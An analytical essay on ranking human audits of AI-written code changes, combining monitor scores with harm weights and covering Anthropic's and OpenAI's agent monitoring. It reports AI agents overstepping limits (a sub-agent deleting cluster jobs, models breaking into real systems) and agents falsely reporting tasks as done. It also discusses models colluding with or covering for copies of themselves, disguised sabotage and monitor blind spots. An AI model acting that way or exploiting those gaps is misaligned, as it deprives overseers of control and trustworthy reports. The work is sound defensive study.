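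OpenAI takes the opposite approach. In March 2026, its main monitor was its most capable model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the model sometimes reviewed its own work. One objection is that a model working against the company would not report itself. OpenAI replies that the misbehaviour it has seen comes mainly from models that are too eager to finish a task, and that a second copy of the model has no evident reason to cover for that. The company also has older models review the same sessions, and accepts that it needs to measure whether models collude.

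Suppose, using invented figures, that the strongest model catches 90% of harmful changes when it reports honestly and a weaker one catches 60%. The strongest model is then the better monitor unless the chance that it would stay silent is above one in three (0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6). For accidents, that chance is close to zero, so the strongest model is clearly better.

For sabotage, the relevant chance is that the monitor stays silent *given* that another copy of it has just written a harmful change on purpose. This is much higher than the chance that a randomly chosen session involves scheming, and it could plausibly reach one in three.

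A team that has the budget for two readings should therefore use both models, calibrate them separately and keep both scores. If the older model gives a change a high score and the strongest gives it a low one, the change deserves an audit, even though the older model will usually have misunderstood the code. The second reading adds less if both models tend to miss the same things, and an older model can cost more to run than a newer one.

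### Anthropic's results in February 2026

Anthropic gives its most detailed figures for sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. A small minority had opted out, for example because they handled user data. The supervising model read the whole session so far each time it ran, so it covered more than 10% of all actions.

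The supervisor produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false positive, and a tool built on the same model summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the supervisors nor employees found any action in real use that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was worried about.

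Anthropic also measured the supervisor's recall on four small sets of test sessions, in what it calls an early pilot. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Sessions | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle misbehaviour | 187 | 91% | 86–95% |
| Simple model-written sessions from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 91–100% |
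| Sessions from research trainees working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 88–100% |
| Real sessions that people edited by hand | 5 | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |

The intervals account for chance in a small sample, but they apply to real harm only if the test sessions resemble it, which is doubtful here. Models much older than Opus 4.6 generated many of the sessions or parts of them, and a stronger model might do its harm less visibly. The hand-edited sessions are the most realistic, but there are only five, and a monitor that catches half of such cases would still catch all five about 3% of the time. Nobody had revised those five to make them harder to catch. Tests like these can expose a broken monitor and help a team compare two versions of a prompt, but they can't establish that the supervisor would catch 91% of sabotage by a current model.

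Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for these tests, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them. Recall at a cut-off that produces 10,000 positives a week is also little help in predicting which sessions would be among the 20 that a person reads. To predict that, a team needs to know how often harmful sessions rank at the very top.

Anthropic did not test the Sonnet filter either. If the supervisor catches 91% of the harmful sessions it covers, the filter keeps 90% of those, and the summaries lead the researcher to open half of the sessions kept, then a person reads only 41% of the covered harmful sessions (0.91 × 0.9 × 0.5). The 90% and 50% are guesses, so a team should measure recall at the point where a person opens the file.

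Sending people far more transcripts might not help much. Employees sometimes have to approve an agent's commands before it runs them, but Anthropic considers this check weak, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop being careful.

### Coverage in August 2026, and METR's review

Anthropic's next full report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, lists the sampling rates for the company's offline monitoring, meaning monitoring that reads traffic after the event:

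| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects by common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
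| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from agent software reached the fuller monitor at some point. After a second stage removed false positives, researchers reviewed about 50 sessions a week by hand, compared with about 20 in February.

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads one item in 500. A change from an unread session has no suspicion score, so the queue should give it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves its probability at the base rate. If a program fills in a zero instead, unmonitored work goes to the bottom of the queue. A team can avoid most of these gaps by having a monitor read every change and sampling only the sessions, since there are far fewer changes than tool calls. Anthropic's August report lists its pull request reviews among the measures that can block an action, separately from offline monitoring.

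An accident described by ai.rud.is shows the consequences of gaps in monitoring coverage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use, so people found out only when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

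Anthropic had said in the spring that it aimed to improve coverage. The August figures are for mid-July. On 31 August, the company announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it missed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. An outside partner ran those tests, and the monitoring of internal coding agents did not cover them, so the episode is better evidence about coverage than about the monitor's judgement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another gap in coverage. The first search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple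 signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them, just under 2%. It found no further incidents as serious. A first stage that takes little compute makes a search on that scale possible, but a monitor in the second stage can't flag transcripts that the first stage discards.

Outside reviewers have criticized Anthropic's monitoring. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and only slightly to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from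 the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers outside the company can't examine the withheld examples, so the review is a good reason to discount the published recall figures, but it doesn't show by how much.

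### OpenAI's results in March 2026

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the remainder coming mainly from custom or local set-ups. Over five months, the monitoring had covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI sends the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes, which would be quick enough for a review queue if sensitive changes wait for their score before merging.

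A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 sessions a week that Anthropic's researchers were reading by August. The two companies differ greatly in coverage and choice of monitor, but both have narrowed a very large volume of work to roughly what a small team can read.

The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised a serious case. If it read 20 million sessions and catches every serious case, zero alerts would put the rate of such cases below about 1 in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence. If it catches half of them, that upper limit rises to about 1 in 3.3 million, and if it catches almost none, there is no useful limit.

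OpenAI's evidence here is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and others they hadn't. Employees report what they notice, so this tests the monitor on the more visible cases, which probably don't include changes that an agent deliberately made to look ordinary.

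## Combining the two signals into one ranking

Multiplying a change's harm weight by its calibrated probability of harm gives the expected harm of letting the change in unread. A ranking of audits also has to allow for the fact that auditors miss some harmful changes and that some audits take longer than others:

value of an audit = probability of harm × harm weight × chance the auditor notices ÷ cost of the audit

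If a team measures audit effort in hours, this value is the expected harm that an hour of auditing prevents. Auditors start with the change with the highest value and work down until their time runs out.

### Why the highest value goes first

If an auditor spends an hour on a change where auditing prevents 2 units of harm per hour, while a change where it would prevent 5 goes unread, moving that hour to the unread change would prevent 3 more units. Auditing changes in order of harm prevented per hour, highest first, leaves no such improvement to make, except at the end of the week, when the next audit may be too long for the time left. This exception matters little if the budget covers dozens of audits.

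Search theory has long used the same rule without the harm weight. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a target that lies in one of several boxes. Each box takes a certain time to search, and a searcher who opens the right box may still miss the target. To find it in the shortest expected time, the searcher should always search the box with the highest value of *p* × *q* ÷ *t* next, where *p* is the current probability that the target is there, *q* is the chance of noticing it if it is there, and *t* is the search time. Lidbetter credits the first solution to Blackwell. The audit rule adds the harm weight because some harmful changes are more important to find than others, which is not true of the targets in this problem.

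In Lidbetter's version, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability for a box, but not to zero, and the same holds for audits. If auditors notice half of all harmful changes, a second person's reading of a change is worth about half as much as the first, provided the two people tend to miss different things. So if one change is worth ten times as much to read as the next in the queue, a second reading of it is worth about five times as much as a first reading of the next one.

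A team doesn't need to know in advance how many audits it will finish. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove in *A new perspective on classification* that taking cases in decreasing order of predicted reward is still the best plan when the number that can be handled is uncertain, as it can be for a bank's fraud investigators.

The rule assumes that the probabilities don't change when people start searching. Most of Lidbetter's review concerns a game in which someone hides the target on purpose. If all boxes have the same chance of detection, the hider's best plan makes every box equally worth opening first, and the searcher's best plan is to open them in a random order. This is a reason to choose some audits at random to guard against deliberate harm.

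### Stakes and costs in tax audits

Nobody has published a comparison of these rankings on code changes with known harm, but the IRS, the US tax agency, faces a similar choice because it can audit well under 1% of tax returns. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 71,900 returns that the IRS had audited at random between 2010 and 2014 to estimate what different ways of choosing returns would find. They fixed the number of audits at 0.644% of taxpayers and ranked the returns in two ways, both using a random forest, a type of machine-learning model.

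| Ranking | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found nothing substantial | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability of underreporting | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| By expected amount underreported | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Ranking by expected amount found more than three times as much money, although almost a quarter of its audits found nothing. Similarly, if an audit team switches from ranking by suspicion to ranking by expected harm, its auditors may report fewer finds per week, and a manager who counts finds would conclude that the new queue was worse. Customs agencies have the same problem when choosing which imports to inspect, and *GraphFC* (2023), a system for making that choice, predicts both the likelihood of fraud and the revenue an inspection would raise.

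The IRS data also shows how much dividing by cost can matter. Black and colleagues repeated the exercise with a fixed budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits. Choosing returns by expected amount alone used up the money on expensive audits and found $2.2 billion. Choosing them by expected amount per dollar of audit cost found $21.1 billion. But those audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes, because an audit in the highest income group could cost up to 41 times as much as the least costly ones. Part of that cost difference came from the agency's own practices, since it audits many poorer taxpayers by mail and treats a missing reply as an admission.

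Dividing by audit hours pushes long and complicated code changes down the queue. That is right if the hours are unavoidable, but some of them may come from poor descriptions or from agents that bundle unrelated edits. In those cases, it is better to send the change back for splitting than to leave it unread. Sensitive code also tends to need longer audits. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 73.6% of respondents would accept a low-risk AI-written cleanup that had passed its automated tests without asking for more explanation. For AI-written changes to authentication or security code, the figure was 5.4%.

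A team can estimate how much effort a change will take to review before anyone starts reading it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that makes this prediction from simple features such as file types and the size of the edit. In a test on 33,707 pull requests by agents, the 20% that the model selected included 69% of those that went on to need the most effort.

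In most queues, though, audit time and the auditor's chance of noticing a problem will probably affect the ranking less than the harm weight and the probability of harm, because they vary less. Few audits take more than ten times as long as others, while harm weights can differ by a factor of 100 and probabilities of harm by a factor of several hundred. The example below assumes that every audit takes the same time and that auditors notice every problem.

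### Likelihood ratios for bands of scores

Suppose a monitor's scores fall into three bands. High scores occur in 60% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones, medium scores in 30% and 9%, and low scores in 10% and 90%. The likelihood ratios are 60, 3.3 and 0.11. If 1 in 1,000 changes is harmful, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of harm of 5.7%, 0.33% and 0.011%.

Ranking changes by likelihood ratio gives the highest recall of harmful changes that the same scores allow at every false-positive rate, but only if the likelihood ratios are correct. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) explains the result for medical tests.

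The likelihood ratio for one particular result is easy to confuse with the ratio for every result at or above a cut-off. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes this as a long-standing confusion in medical papers. In its example of a blood-sugar test for diabetes, a reading of exactly 98 has a likelihood ratio of 2.68, while a reading of 98 or more has a ratio of 12, because the second group includes people with much higher readings. For the monitor, the ratio for "medium or high" is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. A team that used 9 for a medium score would treat those changes as almost three times as suspicious as they are.

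When harm is rare, the team can rank changes by harm weight × likelihood ratio, without using the base rate. The probability of harm is then almost exactly the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so a different base rate multiplies every value in the queue by the same number and doesn't affect the order. The team still needs the base rate to judge how many audits are worth doing. If it has good evidence that harmful changes are more common in one tier than another, it should also multiply each change's score by the base-rate odds for its tier.

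### A week with 10,000 changes and 200 audits

Suppose 10,000 changes arrive in a week, 10 of them harmful, and the team can audit 200. Tier A holds 500 changes and has a harm weight of 100, tier B holds 2,500 with a weight of 10, and tier C holds 7,000 with a weight of 1. The example assumes that the base rate and the relationship between scores and harm are the same in every tier, which may not be true of a real code base.

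Tier B then has 2.5 harmful changes in an average week, and 60% of them, or 1.5, get high scores. Of its 2,497.5 harmless changes, 1%, or about 25, also get high scores. Tier B therefore has about 26.5 high-scoring changes, each with a value of 10 × 60 = 600. The same steps give the other rows.

| Tier and score | Changes | Harmful changes | Weight × likelihood ratio | Audits | Expected harm caught |
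|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 5.3 | 0.30 | 6,000 | 5.3 | 30.0 |
| B, high | 26.5 | 1.50 | 600 | 26.5 | 15.0 |
| A, medium | 45.1 | 0.15 | 333 | 45.1 | 15.0 |
| C, high | 74.1 | 4.20 | 60 | 74.1 | 4.2 |
| B, medium | 225.5 | 0.75 | 33 | 49.0 | 1.6 |
| A, low | 449.6 | 0.05 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| C, medium | 631.5 | 2.10 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, low | 2,248.0 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, low | 6,294.4 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
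| Total | 10,000 | 10 | | 200 | 65.8 |

The total expected harm is 0.5 × 100 + 2.5 × 10 + 7 × 1 = 82, so the combined ranking catches about 80% of it (65.8 ÷ 82). Medium-scoring changes in tier A rank above high-scoring changes in tier C, even though the tier C changes are 17 times as likely to be harmful, because harm in tier A is 100 times as bad.

Ranking by score alone catches 63% of the expected harm. The team audits all 106 high-scoring changes and uses its remaining 94 audits on a random sample of the 902 medium-scoring ones. Ranking by location alone catches much less. The team audits a random 200 of the 500 changes in tier A, which catches 40% of the expected harm in that tier, or 24% of the total.

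The combined ranking and the score alone catch the same number of harmful changes, about 6.3 of the 10. Both include every high-scoring change and 94 medium-scoring ones, and a medium-scoring change is equally likely to be harmful in any tier. The combined ranking differs only in which 94 it includes: all 45 in tier A and 49 from tier B. Adding location therefore reduces the harm that gets through without catching more harmful changes. The team could get the same 200 audits by sorting on score and breaking ties by tier, but only because this budget covers every high-scoring change.

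These figures are averages over many weeks. Tier A accounts for 50 of the 82 units of expected harm but has a harmful change only about once every two weeks, and in 61% of weeks it has none. A month is therefore too short to tell whether the combined ranking is better than the score alone.

### Four ways of combining the signals

Many teams would start with a simpler rule than a product of weights and ratios. They might audit a change if *either* its tier or its score is high, audit it only if *both* are, or set a separate score threshold for each tier. The fourth scheme is the single ranking by expected harm. With tier A counted as a high location, they compare as follows, along with some variants:

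| Scheme | Audits | Harmful changes caught | Expected harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal high (200 of 601, at random) | 200 | 2.1 | 28% |
| Both signals high | 5 | 0.3 | 37% |
| Separate threshold for each tier, set from one common value | 200 | 6.3 | 80% |
| One ranking by expected harm | 200 | 6.3 | 80% |
| Score alone | 200 | 6.3 | 63% |
| Location alone | 200 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Location first, with ties broken by score | 200 | 0.5 | 57% |

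Doctors have long used the "either" and "both" rules to combine two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the "either" rule usually lowers precision and the "both" rule usually raises it. In *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Broemeling (2011) calls the choice between the rules a quandary and gives an example with two kinds of heart scan. Calling a patient ill if either scan was positive gave a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 30%, while requiring both to be positive gave 60% and 16%.

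Unlike a second scan, a change's location isn't evidence that the change is harmful. In the example, tier A holds 5% of all changes and 5% of the harmful ones. Using the "either" rule to flag tier A changes as well as high-scoring ones raises the number of flagged changes from 106 to 601, but the number of harmful ones among them rises only from 6.0 to 6.2. Requiring both signals leaves precision at 5.7%, the same as flagging on a high score alone.

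**Either signal high.** This rule flags 601 changes, three times as many as the team can audit, and doesn't rank them. If the team ranked them by expected harm and audited the top 200, it would catch 79% of the expected harm, nearly as much as with the full ranking, so the rule works tolerably as a first filter. It would match the derived rule exactly if the team could do all 601 audits and gave tier A a weight above 300, because every change in tier A would then rank above a medium-scoring change in tier B.

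**Requiring both signals to be high** selects five changes, which account for over a third of the expected harm. These are the right five to audit first, so the rule matches the derived one if the team has time for only five audits. If the team has time for 200, the rule leaves 195 unused. Counting tier B as a high location too raises the number of audits to 32 and the share of expected harm caught to 55%, but the rule still excludes tier C, where most of the harmful changes are.

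**Setting a separate threshold for each tier** is equivalent to the derived rule if all the thresholds come from one cut-off value. The minimum likelihood ratio for a tier is that value divided by the tier's weight. In the example the cut-off value is 33, so a change needs a likelihood ratio of at least 0.33 in tier A, 3.3 in tier B and 33 in tier C. The team therefore audits medium and high scores in tier A, high scores and some medium ones in tier B, and only high scores in tier C. If different people set the thresholds by intuition, the tiers will end up with different cut-off values, and the team will use audits in one tier that would prevent more harm in another.

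**Ranking all changes together by expected harm** is the derived rule when every audit takes the same effort and auditors are equally likely to notice a problem wherever a change lands. It reduces to ranking by score alone if all the location weights are equal, and to ranking by location alone if the scores are uninformative. It fills the audit budget exactly, without anyone adjusting thresholds as the volume of changes varies.

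In the example, auditing the most sensitive code first and using scores only to break ties catches 57% of the expected harm, less than ranking by score alone. After auditing the 50 medium- and high-scoring changes in tier A, the team uses its other 150 audits on low-scoring changes in the same tier, which together contain about one harmful change every 60 weeks.

### Harm weights that are wrong by a factor of ten

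To see how much errors in the weights matter, suppose the true weights are 100, 10 and 1, but the team ranks changes using a weight that is ten times too high or too low. When two groups of changes tie, the team picks among them at random.

| Weights the team uses for A, B and C | Expected harm caught | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1 (correct) | 80% | 6.3 |
| 1,000, 10, 1 | 75% | 2.0 |
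| 10, 10, 1 | 70% | 6.3 |
| 100, 100, 1 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 79% | 6.2 |
| 100, 10, 10 | 79% | 6.3 |
| 100, 10, 0.1 | 78% | 2.4 |

Even with a tenfold error, the combined ranking always catches more of the expected harm than the score alone, which catches 63%. The two largest losses occur when tiers A and B have the same weight, because the team then chooses at random between their medium-scoring changes. Breaking ties in favour of the more sensitive tier raises those two rows to 80% and 78%.

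The 75% figure for an excessive tier A weight understates the damage. The excess weight moves 123 audits from tiers B and C to low-scoring changes in tier A, and the number of harmful changes caught falls from 6.3 to 2.0. If some tier C code is more sensitive than its rating, the team will rarely find out, because it has stopped auditing there. The team also collects fewer real examples of harm for improving the monitor.

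Smaller disagreements, like the one between the three engineers who rated the top tier at 30, 100 and 300, hardly matter. Weighting tier A at 30 leads to the same 200 audits as weighting it at 100. A weight of 300 produces a tie for the last 49 audits between low-scoring changes in tier A and medium-scoring ones in tier B, and the choice between them affects the result by at most 1.3 percentage points.

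### Simple rules and a points table

A team may reasonably accept a slightly worse ranking that everyone understands. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, used 165,000 court cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released without bail. They fitted a statistical model to two facts, the defendant's age and number of missed court dates, then rescaled and rounded the results to whole-number points that a person can add up mentally. The points performed almost identically to a random forest that used 64 facts. Similar rules were often competitive with complex models on 22 other datasets. Jung and colleagues argue that people are more likely to adopt and keep using a rule they can apply quickly, and that faults are easier to see in a clear rule.

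The audit rule converts into points easily, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each weight and likelihood ratio, doubling it and rounding gives this table:

| Tier | Points | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | High | 4 |
| B | 2 | Medium | 1 |
| C | 0 | Low | −2 |

A high-scoring change in tier B gets 6 points and a medium-scoring one in tier A gets 5. The totals put all nine groups in the same order as the full calculation, but with other numbers, rounding could create ties or swap neighbouring groups. An engineer can see why a change is near the top of the queue by checking the sum, which takes a few seconds.

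An even simpler rule, which needs no weights, likelihood ratios or base rate, is to give each tier a third of the audits and audit the highest-scoring changes in each. In the example, this catches 79.6% of the expected harm and 5.9 harmful changes, compared with 80.3% and 6.3 for the full calculation. It does well because tier A, with 5% of the changes, gets a third of the audits, which happens to be about what its weight justifies. The split would work less well if tier A were much larger. But the rule has little that can be miscalibrated. If a new version of the monitor gives every change a higher score, the queue stays the same as long as the order within each tier does, whereas fixed score thresholds would flag far too many changes.

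Simple rules make the most sense when a team is new to auditing and has few labelled changes. The full calculation is more useful when the team has several sources of evidence to combine, or when some audits take much longer than others.

### Fitting a model to past changes

With more than one source of evidence, a team can let a statistical model work out how much each should count. Logistic regression is the usual starting point:

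log-odds of harm = *a* + *b*₁ × first monitor's score + *b*₂ × second monitor's score + …

The team fits *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to a set of labelled changes, then converts the model's output into a probability and multiplies it by the harm weight as before. A second input helps more when it adds information the first lacks. In a study of two blood markers for pancreatic cancer described by Broemeling, the better marker ranked a randomly chosen patient with cancer above one without it 87% of the time, and the other marker did so 68% of the time. Combining the two with logistic regression raised this to 91%.

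The main obstacle is the small number of harmful examples. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* repeats a common rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten cases of the outcome for each factor. More careful calculations can give a similar figure. In one example from *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a model that predicts foot ulcers from three factors needs at least 453 patients, 27 of whom develop an ulcer. If one change in 100,000 is harmful, a team that handles 10,000 changes a week would wait more than five years for 27 harmful ones, even if its auditors found them all.

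Extra harmless changes don't make up for this. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that the information in such data depends on the number of rare cases, not the total, and that discarding most of the common cases may lose no precision. A team can therefore keep a modest sample of harmless changes and put its effort into collecting a larger number of harmful ones, mostly by having testers write them.

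Harmful changes written by testers bias the model in two ways. First, they make harm far too common in the labelled set, which affects only the constant *a*. If the set has one harmful change for every ten harmless ones and the true odds are 1 to 999, the team corrects this by subtracting 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99.9) from *a*. Second, the testers decide where to put the changes. If they put half of them in tier A, a model that includes the tier as an input will rate changes in tier A as especially likely to be harmful, only because the testers put so many there. It is safer to leave the tier out of the model and account for location through the harm weight.

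Labels from past audits have a different bias, because auditors mostly read the changes the old queue selected. Jung and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since they could not see what defendants would have done if the judge had decided differently. Black and colleagues avoided it by using the IRS's random audits. A team that wants to train a model on its auditors' verdicts therefore needs to audit some changes at random.

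A model that fits the data well overall may still rank the top cases poorly. Vanderschueren and colleagues point out that ordinary training weights every case equally, including the thousands that nobody will have time to examine. They instead trained models to get the top of the ranking right, and these earned a higher expected profit across a variety of applications. A team can apply the same idea by comparing how much harm each model catches in its top 200 changes, using labelled changes held out of the training data. With only a few dozen harmful examples, this comparison will often be inconclusive, in which case the team should keep the points table.

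## When the two signals are correlated

The combined ranking in the 10,000-change example treated a high score as equally strong evidence in every tier. A real monitor may score password code differently from dashboard code. How much this matters depends on whether the scores differ for harmless changes, harmful ones, or both.

### What decides how to read a score

A team that compares average scores by tier sees the correlation across all changes. That correlation mixes how harmless changes score in each tier, how harmful ones score, and how common harmful changes are there. To read a score within a tier, the team needs only the first two:

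likelihood ratio in a tier = share of the tier's harmful changes with that score ÷ share of its harmless changes with that score

The proportion of harmful changes in the tier matters only for the base-rate odds.

The overall correlation between score and tier can be misleading. If one in ten tier A changes were harmful, 6.9% of tier A changes would get high scores, compared with 1.1% elsewhere. Score and tier would be clearly correlated, but a high score would still have a likelihood ratio of 60 in every tier. If instead the base rate stayed at its original value, but harmful changes in tier A got high scores 30% of the time rather than 60%, the likelihood ratio there would halve. The share of tier A changes with high scores would fall only from 1.06% to 1.03%, which is too little to notice on a chart of average scores.

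Statisticians call two signals *conditionally dependent* if they remain linked among cases with the same true status. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, explain that a grouping such as a patient's clinic can shift a medical test's results for healthy people, change how well the test separates the ill from the healthy, or help predict the illness itself. A code tier could do all three at once.

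Pooling data from different groups can make a test look more or less accurate than it is. Janes and colleagues invented data for two clinics where the test is equally accurate, but healthy patients at one clinic get higher results. If 83% of the patients at that clinic are ill, against 36% at the other, pooling the data makes the test look more accurate than it is. If half the patients at each clinic are ill, pooling makes it look less accurate.

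### Why scores might differ by tier

A monitor may give changes to security code high suspicion scores even when they are harmless. Security code is full of words like "bypass" and "privilege", and a monitor that has to look for weakened permission checks will have more to report when a change edits one.

A monitor that is given the file path may also raise its score because the file is sensitive, which the harm weight already accounts for. This double counting raises the scores of both harmful and harmless changes.

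Harm in sensitive places may also be subtler. Strict tests and experienced owners remove blatant mistakes there before the monitor sees them, and a saboteur has the most reason to disguise a change there. If so, the monitor gives harmful changes in the top tier lower suspicion scores than those elsewhere.

These explanations are conjectures until a team measures its own monitor, and even a real effect may be too small to matter. For example, Janes and colleagues found that newborn hearing test results for healthy ears clearly varied with age, but age and sex together explained less than 1% of the variation.

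### The same week with correlated scores

The table below uses the same 10,000 changes, 200 audits and harm weights as the earlier example. Only the monitor's scores for tier A changes are different. The last two columns compare a team that uses the original likelihood ratios for every tier with one that uses the correct ratios for each tier.

| What differs in tier A | Harmless changes: high, medium, low | Harmful changes: high, medium, low | Expected harm caught, same ratios everywhere | Expected harm caught, ratios per tier |
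|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1%, 9%, 90% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless changes score higher | 10%, 30%, 60% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Harmful changes score lower | 1%, 9%, 90% | 30%, 30%, 40% | 62% | 63% |
| Every change moves up one band | 10%, 90%, 0% | 90%, 10%, 0% | 75% | 80% |

When harmless changes score higher, tier A has about 50 high-scoring changes instead of 5, and 150 medium-scoring ones instead of 45. Together with the high-scoring changes in tier B, they use up the whole audit budget. Nobody audits tier C, and the team catches 1.9 harmful changes instead of 6.3. Correcting the ratios doesn't help. A medium score in tier A should have a ratio of 1, not 3.3, but when multiplied by the weight of 100, it still outranks a high score in tier C, so the team audits the same 200 changes. The monitor separates harmful from harmless changes less well in tier A, and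 only a better monitor or more audits can make up for that.

Subtler harm does the most damage, and using the correct ratios recovers less than one percentage point of it. The correct ratios move the last 49 audits from medium-scoring changes in tier B to low-scoring changes in tier A. 40% of tier A's harmful changes now score low, but they are mixed in with 450 harmless ones.

Correct ratios matter in the last row, which shows what could happen if the monitor saw the path and moved every tier A change up a band. A team using the original ratios uses 123 audits on medium-scoring tier A changes that would otherwise have scored low, and catches 2.0 harmful changes instead of 6.3, the same loss as from a tier A weight ten times too high. With ratios of 9 for a high score in tier A and 0.11 for a medium one, the team catches 6.3 again.

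### Correcting for the tier

The most direct correction is to estimate likelihood ratios separately for each tier, but this takes more labelled examples. If a team divides 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless changes equally among three tiers, each tier gets about 67 harmful and 667 harmless ones. If 0.5% of harmless changes reach the monitor's top band, that band will contain only about three harmless changes from each tier. Chance could easily make that count one or six, and the likelihood ratio would differ sixfold between those two cases. Testers would also have to write harmful examples for every tier.

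*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives some idea of how many examples are enough. Advani trained simple text classifiers to detect false success, where an agent reports a task as done when it isn't, in simulated customer service. One classifier ranked a false success above a genuine one about 85% of the time on new tasks in familiar domains. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the figure fell to 69%. Adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 79%, and adding 100 raised it to 83%. A more flexible classifier got worse with the same additions, so a team with few examples per tier should keep its model simple. Code tiers may differ less than airline and retail tasks do, in which case fewer examples would be enough.

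A second approach, which needs no labels, is to replace each score with its percentile within the tier, so a change at the 99th percentile scored higher than 99% of the tier's changes. Janes and colleagues calculate percentiles among healthy cases only and show that this amounts to giving each group its own cut-off so that all groups have the same false-positive rate. Almost all code changes are harmless, so percentiles among all of a tier's changes have nearly the same effect. Using percentiles corrects for a monitor that scores one tier too high, as long as its scores are fine-grained enough to preserve the order of changes within the tier.

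However, percentiles erase real differences in risk along with the false ones, because every tier has 1% of its changes in its top 1%. Suppose a compromised agent makes 25 of tier A's 500 changes harmful. About 20 changes then get high scores, 15 of them harmful, but only five can be in the top 1%. The other 15 high-scoring changes get percentiles that routine edits would get in a normal week. The top 1% of a tier with no harmful changes still looks as suspicious as usual. Percentiles also hide differences in accuracy, since the top 1% may be strong evidence in one tier and weak evidence in another. A team that uses percentiles should keep the raw scores, watch for sudden rises in any tier, and multiply by each tier's base-rate odds if random audits have produced good estimates of them.

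Hiding the path from the monitor removes only some of the double counting, because other information also reveals where the code belongs. A function called check_password does so under any file name. So does a list of the programs that use the edited code, but without that list the monitor will miss harm like the shortened logs in the shared library example. Hiding the path may be more useful as an experiment in which the team scores a few hundred harmless changes twice, once with the real path and once with an invented path from a low tier. If the path makes a large difference to the scores, separate ratios for each tier can correct for it without removing context from the monitor.

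With dozens of harmful examples in every tier, a team can fit a joint model:

log-odds of harm = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ × score

Here *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are a constant and a slope for tier *t*. A low slope means scores separate harmful from harmless changes poorly in that tier. A multilevel version of the model pulls the values for tiers with few examples towards the average, which makes them less erratic. The constants depend on where testers put the harmful examples, a problem that was also a reason to leave the tier out of the earlier model. The team can fix this by correcting each tier's constant for that tier's mix of harmful and harmless examples. The model is also harder to explain and check than a points table.

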